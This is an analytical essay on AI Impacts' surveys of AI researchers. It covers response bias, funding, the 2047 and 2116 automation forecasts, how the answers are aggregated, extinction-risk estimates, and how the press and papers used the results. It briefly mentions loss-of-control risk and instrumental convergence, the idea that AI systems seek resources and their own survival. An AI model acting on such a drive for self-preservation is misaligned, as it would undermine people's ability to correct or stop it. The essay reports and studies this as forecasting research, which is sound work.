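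None of these checks can detect a difference of opinion that is unrelated to job, region, seniority or prior interest. Someone who has hardly thought about AI risk may be more likely to answer because AI makes them uneasy, or less likely because they find speculation about the future silly. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see what difference it makes. If the extra money brought in many reluctant people and their answers were similar to everyone else's, the bias would probably be small. But more money may not persuade them to answer. When a commenter proposed offering $100 to a smaller sample, the survey's team replied that it had tried $100 the year before and that this had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

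### The funders and the choice of questions

Scientific American also reported that some researchers suspected the views of AI Impacts' funders had influenced the survey questions. AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which are connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has become increasingly concerned about AI. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey.

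Grace replied that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She also thought it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on payments to reduce non-response bias and then introduce the same bias to satisfy a donor. She cited her article on the counterarguments to existential risk from AI as evidence that she does not simply promote one side. The team has published its questions and anonymized data, so critics can check for distortions themselves.

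These replies make deliberate distortion unlikely, but they don't fully answer Dietterich and van Erven. Researchers who sincerely think extinction is an important subject will ask about it, whoever funds them. Grace responds that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers consider extinction a real concern. She also notes that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. The choice of questions affects which subjects make the news, but it doesn't by itself explain why so many people chose 5% when they could have entered zero.

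### A larger survey with a lower response rate

In 2025 O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) published a survey of 4,260 AI researchers, 53% more than ESPAI had in 2023. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that they ran it in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models arrived. Grace considers the UCL survey's methods worse than ESPAI's. Its response rate was 4%, compared with ESPAI's 15%, and the UCL team apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. She found no report of efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias, and considered the choice of whom to invite less transparent than ESPAI's practice of inviting everyone from six named venues.

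The differences in design are real, though Grace is comparing a rival survey with her own. The larger sample does not make up for them, because extra respondents reduce random error, which is already small with 2,778 people, but do not correct bias if the respondents are unrepresentative. But a 4% response rate is no more proof of bias than a 15% rate is, and the UCL team reached people in industry, academia and government in more than 90 countries.

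The two surveys' figures on extinction measure different things. The UCL team asked, "What worries you most about AI?" and let people answer in their own words, according to Karanam, a member of the team. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% mentioned existential risk, although a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. This 3% is a share of people, whereas ESPAI's 5% is a median probability. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The UCL result suggests that extinction is seldom the first worry that comes to researchers' minds, but it can't show whether ESPAI's median is too high.

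## What the researchers forecast and how the forecasts have held up

In the best-known forecast from AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, AI researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In October 2025 AI Impacts still described the results of its 2024 round as "coming soon", so the 2023 answers are still the fullest. They are best read as a record of what the field believed then.

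AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives forecasts for two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both milestones concern what is possible, so the dates are not forecasts of when people will lose their jobs. The table shows when the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in each survey round.

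| Round | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the next fourteen months. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those months, which probably explains much of the change. The 2023 survey also drew on more conferences, but this made almost no difference.

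### Every task and every occupation

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but the 2023 forecast puts it 69 years later. Chance can't explain such a large gap, because 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. AI Impacts asked different people about each milestone, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

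The most likely explanation is what people had in mind just before they answered. Those given the FAOL question had already forecast when machines could do particular jobs, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate has good reason to choose a late date for all jobs. "Every task" is more abstract and may make people think of things computers already do. Giving both groups the same preliminary questions could test this explanation.

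The gap also looks larger in years than in probabilities. The FAOL forecast reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, so it rises an average of half a percentage point a year. The HLMI forecast reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, an average of two points a year. If everyone became five points more confident, the FAOL date would move about ten years earlier and the HLMI date two or three. For the same reason, the 48-year drop in the FAOL date between 2022 and 2023 need not reflect a large change of opinion.

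### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the years in which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with settled beliefs would give answers that fit the same probability curve whichever way the question was asked.

People asked for the probability of an event by a given year forecast later dates than people asked for the year when it reaches a given probability. In the 2016 round, people asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance gave a median answer of 40 years, but those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The same pattern appeared for most of the tasks and occupations. Perhaps naming a date encourages people to picture the event happening, while entering a probability reminds them that it might not.

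AI Impacts has kept both versions and combines the answers, so the result does not depend entirely on one wording. However, the result is a compromise between two inconsistent sets of beliefs, and the truth may not lie between them.

### From three answers to one curve

Each person supplies three points. AI Impacts fits a curve to them, which gives the chance that the milestone has arrived by any given date, and then averages everyone's curves.

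It uses the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, for the individual curves. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, its shape and its scale, so it usually cannot pass through three points exactly. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. A gamma curve that matches the first two answers reaches 90% after about 53 years, so no gamma curve matches all three.

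Extrapolation is a bigger worry for distant dates. The year 2116 was 93 years away at the time of the survey, and half the respondents gave probabilities only for years decades before 2116. For them, the late part of the curve comes from the gamma formula rather than from any answer they gave.

The choice of how to combine the curves matters more. Take two respondents, Ana and Ben, and give each the simplest gamma curve, in which the chance of arrival within *t* years is

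1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is the time by which that person thinks the chance is 50%. Ana's *m* is 10 years and Ben's is 100. The mean of their two probabilities reaches 50% after 26 years. But the median of their two dates, which for two people is simply the midpoint, is 55 years. Both figures are fair summaries of the same two opinions.

With a third respondent, Cleo, whose *m* is 40 years, the mean and the median of the probabilities also differ.

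| Years after the survey | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 75% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Ben | 7% | 13% | 29% | 50% |
| Cleo | 16% | 29% | 58% | 82% |
| Mean | 24% | 39% | 61% | 77% |
| Median | 16% | 29% | 58% | 82% |

Here the median is Cleo's curve, which reaches 50% after 40 years, while the mean reaches it after 31. Ana's confidence raises the mean in the early years, and Ben's doubt lowers it in the later ones. A mean therefore gives both an early and a very late arrival a higher probability than the middle respondent does.

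AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 data along these lines, Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). It replaces the gamma curves with flexible ones that match each person's answers exactly, which changes the combined result only a little. It uses medians, though Adamczewski was unsure which method was best and considered the mean reasonable too. The median has the advantage of giving the same curve whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability.

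Adamczewski also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers. When the two were reported separately, readers mostly used the HLMI answers. On the merged data, the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That is much more cautious than the "50% by 2047" forecast from the same survey. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, so a quarter of all respondents considered full automation by then almost impossible and another quarter thought it more likely than not.

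The code is public, so anyone can rerun the analysis with other choices, though the experts will still disagree. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. A reader who wants a single probability to act on, and doesn't know which researchers to trust, has some reason to prefer the mean, because it treats their disagreement as uncertainty.

### How likely researchers think a disaster is

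The three versions of the extinction question produced these estimates.

| Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. For example, if five people answered 1%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median would be 5% and the mean would be 16.2%.

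Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction, so the second probability in the table cannot be higher than the first. Yet its median and mean estimates are both higher. People tend to find an event more believable once someone suggests how it could happen, so naming a specific cause, as van Erven wanted, would probably not have lowered the numbers.

In a separate question, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI. On average they gave 23% to "extremely good", 29% to "on balance good", 21% to "more or less neutral", 18% to "on balance bad" and 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They therefore thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 9% is well below the 16% average for extinction or disempowerment, even though "extremely bad" would seem to cover both. Having to divide a fixed total among five outcomes may have lowered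 the estimate for each. Some respondents may also think that disempowerment would not necessarily be extremely bad.

This leaves it unclear how much of the risk is literal extinction, which Grace considers one of the survey's main limitations. She suspects the share is low, because some respondents wrote about other catastrophes, and researchers she has met often seem more worried about those. The common summary "a 5% chance of extinction" is therefore misleading.

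Grace also discusses an experiment that Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023. One group of people saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the chance of extinction as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

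Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that if 5% meant something tiny, it would be hard to say what the many answers of 10% or 50% meant. To her knowledge, only one experiment has found the effect, and even if it is real, the lower figures may not be more accurate. Finally, if careful thought led people to tiny numbers, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should give lower estimates, but they give somewhat higher ones.

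Her first two replies are convincing against the idea that people were simply rounding up, but less so against the possibility that they have no firm number in mind. A percentage scale suggests numbers between 1 and 100, the lightning example suggests much smaller ones, and someone without a settled view may follow either suggestion. The answers from researchers who had thought most about AI don't settle the matter, since anyone who considers the risk negligible has little reason to keep thinking about it. The experiment also changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which mattered.

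The survey also found concern in answers that did not involve small probabilities. AI Impacts showed respondents an argument by Stuart Russell that a highly capable system will pursue a badly specified objective at the expense of things people care about. Of about 1,300 respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. While 31% thought working on it was more valuable than working on other problems, 30% thought it was less valuable. But 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it had at the time.

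Other risks troubled the researchers more than extinction did. When AI Impacts listed eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, 86% said that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

### What they expected after human-level AI

Some of the questions concerned takeoff. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and estimated what would follow. The median answers were:

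| Event | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
| Machines become vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

Another group, of 299 people, judged the intelligence explosion argument directly. In the survey's version, AI does nearly all research and development, and the resulting feedback makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Of the group, 29% thought the argument was probably right, 24% gave it about even odds and 47% thought it was probably wrong.

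The typical respondent in 2023 expected a great acceleration, but not a quick one. This is weak evidence against the fastest scenarios, since few of these researchers study the growth of technology and there was almost nothing to measure at the time. METR has since estimated a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which is still far below tenfold.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Forecasts for the distant future can't be scored yet, but some forecasts for single tasks can. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to, so a milestone can be reached before anyone demonstrates it.

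Early results suggest that researchers underestimated how fast AI would progress on computer-based work. In 2016 they gave AI a 50% chance of being able to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could do so by the end of 2022. In 2023 they gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do each of two tasks without help by 2028: build a payment-processing website from scratch, and download and fine-tune a language model. Both tasks are routine compared with the research that AI was leading at Anthropic by August 2026.

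The largest miss was in mathematics. The 2023 respondents gave AI a 50% chance, by around 2050, of solving a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. If the respondents thought success equally likely in every year, their forecast implied only about an 8% chance by that month.

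A later group, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, was less surprised but still divided. The panel questions the same experts repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of the panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

The question now has an answer, so these forecasts can be scored. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

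- For the 81% forecast, (1 − 0.81)² = 0.04
- For the 30% forecast, (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49

The optimists forecast far better, but even they may not have expected a proof so soon. An 81% chance of a proof within the fifteen years to 2040 is about 10% a year if the chance is the same each year, and a 30% chance is about 2% a year.

One event can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, because things with an 8% chance do happen. A proper test would take every task whose 50% date has passed, including those whose forecasts nobody remembers, and check whether AI could do about half of them by their dates. Picking out the Riemann hypothesis is a little like collecting historical discontinuities by asking people for examples, since the striking cases come to mind first.

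Other forecasts from 2023 look more reasonable so far. Respondents expected AI to be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in the early 2040s. That now seems late, but agents still could not do open-ended research on their own in the 2026 tests. Respondents expected AI to be able to physically install the wiring in a new house by around 2040, and progress in mathematics and code does not show that this date is wrong. Only 20% thought it likely that users in 2028 would be able to learn an AI system's true reasons for a choice, a forecast that cannot be checked until then.

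The missed forecasts for single tasks are a reason to expect HLMI before 2047, but they don't show how much earlier. HLMI requires machines to be better than people at every task, so its date depends on the last task they master. If AI had a 90% chance of mastering each of 39 tasks by some year, and the tasks were independent, the chance of mastering all of them would be under 2%. Real tasks are not independent, because one advance often helps with many, so the true figure would be much higher. The calculation still shows how someone can be wrong about most single tasks without being far wrong about HLMI.

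It is less clear that the respondents reasoned this way. As a group, they expected machines to beat people at every task by 2047, about three years before they expected AI to solve a famous mathematics problem. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since human mathematicians had not solved such problems either, but they fit the other signs that the dates depended on what each question brought to mind.

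Three years later, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic AI researcher, says it is now very hard to find concrete tasks that AI researchers are sure AI won't be able to do soon. It adds that some of these researchers, when asked, expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but seem to carry on with their lives as before. This is one person's impression, and it covers only cognitive work. If it is right, a survey today would give much earlier dates.

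### How other surveys compare

The date of 2047 is in line with earlier surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and found a median forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, rising to 90% by 2075. Their milestone was a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar than doing every task better than anyone. Because the later survey gave a similar date for the harder milestone, the two surveys imply that experts' forecasts for the easier one moved earlier over the decade.

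*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that people who take part in such surveys may be unusually optimistic about what their field can achieve, which would make their forecast dates too early. So far, the dates for computer-based tasks have tended to be too late, despite any such optimism.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also asked how much AI will matter. Its median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, which is a large effect but a more ordinary one than machines outdoing people at everything. This forecast and the HLMI forecast can both be right, because HLMI concerns what machines could do, while the panel asked about AI's effects, and a capability can exist for years before most of the economy uses it.

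According to Responsible AI UK, the team behind the UCL survey valued the answers as a guide to what people close to the technology worry about, not as predictions. The forecasting record gives this approach some support, since researchers can be poor at predicting when a proof will arrive and still know what is wrong with the systems they build. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 51% of the survey's respondents considered artificial general intelligence inevitable. These respondents were also more likely to favor fast development and to see more benefits than risks.

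Some of the disagreement about danger may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. A survey taken at one time can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worried or whether worried people are more likely to learn them.

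Opinion about the pace of AI seems to have changed more than opinion about its dangers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. Of 675 respondents, 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. In the UCL survey of 2024, about four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as fast as possible. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that by November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

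These figures come from different questions asked of different groups, so the rise from 35% to over half is not a measured trend. AI Impacts asked about progress in general, not about the most advanced systems, and did not include stopping as a possible answer. Changes in wording greatly affected the answers about extinction and automation, so some of the difference here could come from the questions alone. Finding out how many researchers have changed their minds would require asking a comparable group the 2023 question again.

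## How a small team did this work and who has used it

AI Impacts has done this research with very few people. It grew out of an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes, turned to AI, and hired researchers a few at a time. According to an undated AI Impacts recruitment page, the organization had three regular staff. In October 2023, around when the first survey invitations went out, it listed four people working full time: Rick Korzekwa, Zach Stein-Perlman, Harlan Stewart and Jeffrey Heninger. Grace, the first author of the survey paper, was not on that list.

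By late November 2026 Grace was the only researcher left. AI Impacts now lists the other four among its 18 past contributors. Two people provide support, one of them a freelance contractor.

The project's leadership is less clear. In February 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether people can control advanced AI models, described one of its senior researchers, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun, as acting director of AI Impacts. He co-wrote the 2023 survey paper. Palisade doesn't say when he was appointed, so he may or may not have directed the project during 2025. The November 2026 staff page names no director and doesn't mention him.

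Most of the money has come from two sources. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to AI Impacts, totaling $1,511,893. They include $32,000 in 2016, $364,893 in 2022, $345,000 for the expert survey, and $620,000 in 2023 that was meant to last two years. The other main donor is Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $546,000 from him. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists another $179,000 from Tallinn and $162,000 from the Future of Life Institute. In 2026 the fund listed $112,000 from Tallinn and $239,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

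General-support grants totaled almost $1.9 million in 2022 and 2023, compared with $351,000 in the 2026 round. The four researchers left at some point in between. The grants alone don't show whether they left because money was short, since donors also have less reason to give to a project that is losing its staff.

### One page per question

Each question on the wiki has its own page, with a conclusion at the top and the evidence below. For example, the result on the page about the growth of ships feeds into the page that counts discontinuities, which bears on the estimate for AI. A reader who doubts that estimate can trace it back to a tonnage figure and correct that figure without redoing everything else. AI Impacts intends its pages to be "continuously revised" as disagreements come up, and to mention those disagreements.

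For several years this worked well for the main page on discontinuities. The page grew from two large examples in September 2015 to a study of 38 trends by its last revision in 2021. Researchers corrected errors as it grew, and anyone who followed a link to the page got the newer version.

Other pages have not been maintained. In January 2026 the wiki still listed the full-time staff as of October 2023. Heninger, who made the last change to that page, has since left. In June 2026 the donation page still described the project as "not fully funded through 2023". The recruitment page states that the project isn't hiring and, a few lines later, that it is accepting applications.

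An outdated research page can mislead people because other pages rely on it, whereas an outdated staff list does little harm. When Grace revises her view of how common jumps are, for example, somebody has to rewrite every page that depends on it. Links make those pages easy to find, but one researcher can't keep hundreds of conclusions current while also running a survey.

Larger teams also struggle to keep up with AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, needed two updates that year because AI was advancing too fast for its annual schedule, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND.

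### Odd questions and slow answers

A small group with patient donors can work on questions that few other employers would pay anyone to answer. A technology company or a university department would be unlikely to spend several years studying whether ships, cotton gins and syphilis treatments improved suddenly. AI Impacts could also repeat the same survey questions over eight years, which made it possible to see that researchers' forecasts had changed.

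AI Impacts has also shared data freely, including Grace's judgments about individual jumps and the anonymized survey answers. In December 2024, nearly a year after the survey results appeared, Weinstein-Raun announced on its blog that the code for analyzing the survey was now public.

Outside review has been uneven. Most of the project's work appeared on its own website, where nobody had to approve it first, and one person judged every jump. Readers such as Sempere provided some of the missing review, but they choose what interests them, so a page on the energy efficiency of butterflies, for example, may never be read critically.

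Researchers answered the survey in October 2023, the results appeared online in January 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025. By then the answers were two years old, and the 2024 round was still unpublished. After a busy 2024, which included an essay competition with $25,000 in prizes, the blog had no new posts between mid-December 2024 and the end of October 2025.

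These delays matter much more for forecasts than for historical research, because a forecast about language models goes out of date within months, while facts such as the length of the George Washington Bridge in 1931 don't change. RAND's review argues that if AI transforms society in the late 2020s, even yearly assessments will be too slow to inform decisions. AI Impacts has not managed to publish the survey every year.

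### The survey in other people's arguments

The survey has traveled much further than the rest of the project's work, and its qualifications have not always gone with it.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the most dangerous AI development. Their agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. They work at MIRI, which houses AI Impacts. They report that 38% of survey respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, and they note that this assumes AI that can outperform people at every task.

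Their introduction uses the survey more loosely, citing it with two other sources for the statement that many experts see around a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. The proposal then argues from "a 10% chance of extinction". But most respondents gave less than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which covers more than extinction. Of the survey's three extinction questions, only the one about losing control of AI had a median of 10%. The other two had medians of 5%, which the proposal's opening sections leave out. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Their argument from this comparison would work nearly as well with 5%.

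Economists have used the survey more sparingly. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, cite it as an example of research on what AI will be able to do. They quote none of its numbers, so they did not need to repeat its caveats. Their own survey asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public how AI will affect the American economy. Like AI Impacts, they told respondents to separate what AI can do from how widely people use it.

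One of their results limits how useful the AI Impacts dates are to economists. The experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly over what effects highly capable AI would have, and much less over when it would arrive. Even a perfectly accurate date for high-level machine intelligence would therefore leave most of this disagreement in place. The economists forecast annual growth of only 3.5% even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

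Reviews of forecasting rely most heavily on the survey's numbers. In its review, RAND reports both the 2047 and 2116 dates and warns that wording changes the answers, that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, and that people who answer may be unusually optimistic about their field. It cites AI Impacts for the last warning.

But the review gets the two milestones wrong. Its summary describes high-level machine intelligence correctly, but a later chapter substitutes Müller and Bostrom's much easier definition. The summary also says full automation of labor requires "economic deployment", when the survey question was only whether people could build the machines. Both mistakes make the 69-year gap between the dates look more sensible than it is, because it would be unsurprising if decades passed between machines matching a typical worker in most jobs and machines actually replacing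 all workers.

Language models wrote most of the text of RAND's review, and its human authors say they had to correct errors that included conflated concepts. This may be one they missed. The review also cites the forecasts as "Grace et al., 2025", using the date of the journal paper, so a reader could easily take 2047 for what researchers believed in 2025.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, written for people choosing careers, is more careful. It compares the dates by which five groups of forecasters saw a 25% chance of AGI. The date was about 2032 for published AI researchers, 2027 for forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, and 2047 for a group of successful political forecasters. The article notes that the groups' definitions differ. It also says that the researchers answered in 2023 and would probably give earlier dates now, that they had been too pessimistic about tasks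 such as writing simple Python code, and that publishing AI papers doesn't make someone good at forecasting. It calls the gap between the researchers' forecasts for tasks and for occupations puzzling, and suggests that they may not have thought carefully about their answers.

The 80,000 Hours article still has a few inaccuracies and omissions. It defines the milestone as AI doing every task better "or" more cheaply than people, but the survey requires both, which is a harder test. It credits the researchers with less selection bias than the other groups but leaves out the survey's 15% response rate. It also reports that they saw about a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion after that milestone, which matches the median answer but doesn't show how many thought it unlikely. These problems don't affect the article's conclusion much, because it concludes only that many researchers in 2023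 considered something like AGI a realistic possibility in the near term.

### The discontinuity study in debates about takeoff

The historical study has had a smaller audience, mostly people who already debate AI takeoff. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites it as evidence that large jumps are rare in fields where people are trying hard to make progress. The way AI Impacts chose its cases doesn't weaken that argument, but the qualification about trying hard is weakly supported because it rests largely on six metrics.

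The ten-year cutoff also matters to people who use the study for AI safety, because a jump too small for AI Impacts to count could still cause a plan to fail if it relies on weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones.

Some users, including Shah, took their base rate from Sempere instead. Sempere's standard for a big jump was looser than AI Impacts', so treating his 24% as the share of technologies with large, robust jumps would give a figure three times his own estimate of that share. Shah chose a much lower figure for AI for other reasons, so the difference hardly affects his conclusion.

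### In the press

Almost all press attention has gone to the survey. According to AI Impacts, the paper on the 2016 round was the 16th most discussed journal article of 2017. In September 2024 *TIME* named Grace one of the 100 most influential people in AI. She told the magazine that she doesn't enjoy running the survey, but thinks people would be more wrong about AI researchers' views without it, because the loudest few on social media give a quite different impression of them.

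The magazine's profile, *Katja Grace* (Pillay, 2024), correctly reports that most respondents gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. It also claims that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritize safety research, but only 70% wanted society to give it a higher priority. It describes the forecast of a 10% chance by 2027 as a decade earlier than the previous survey's, apparently confusing it with the date for a 50% chance, which had moved by 13 years.

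Criticism has spread at least as widely as praise. The AI Impacts website shows 36 automatic notices of links from other sites, and 28 come from the *Scientific American* article on the survey's flaws or copies of it, including translations into Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. Most of these sites seem to republish news automatically, so the count is a poor guide to how many people read the criticism.
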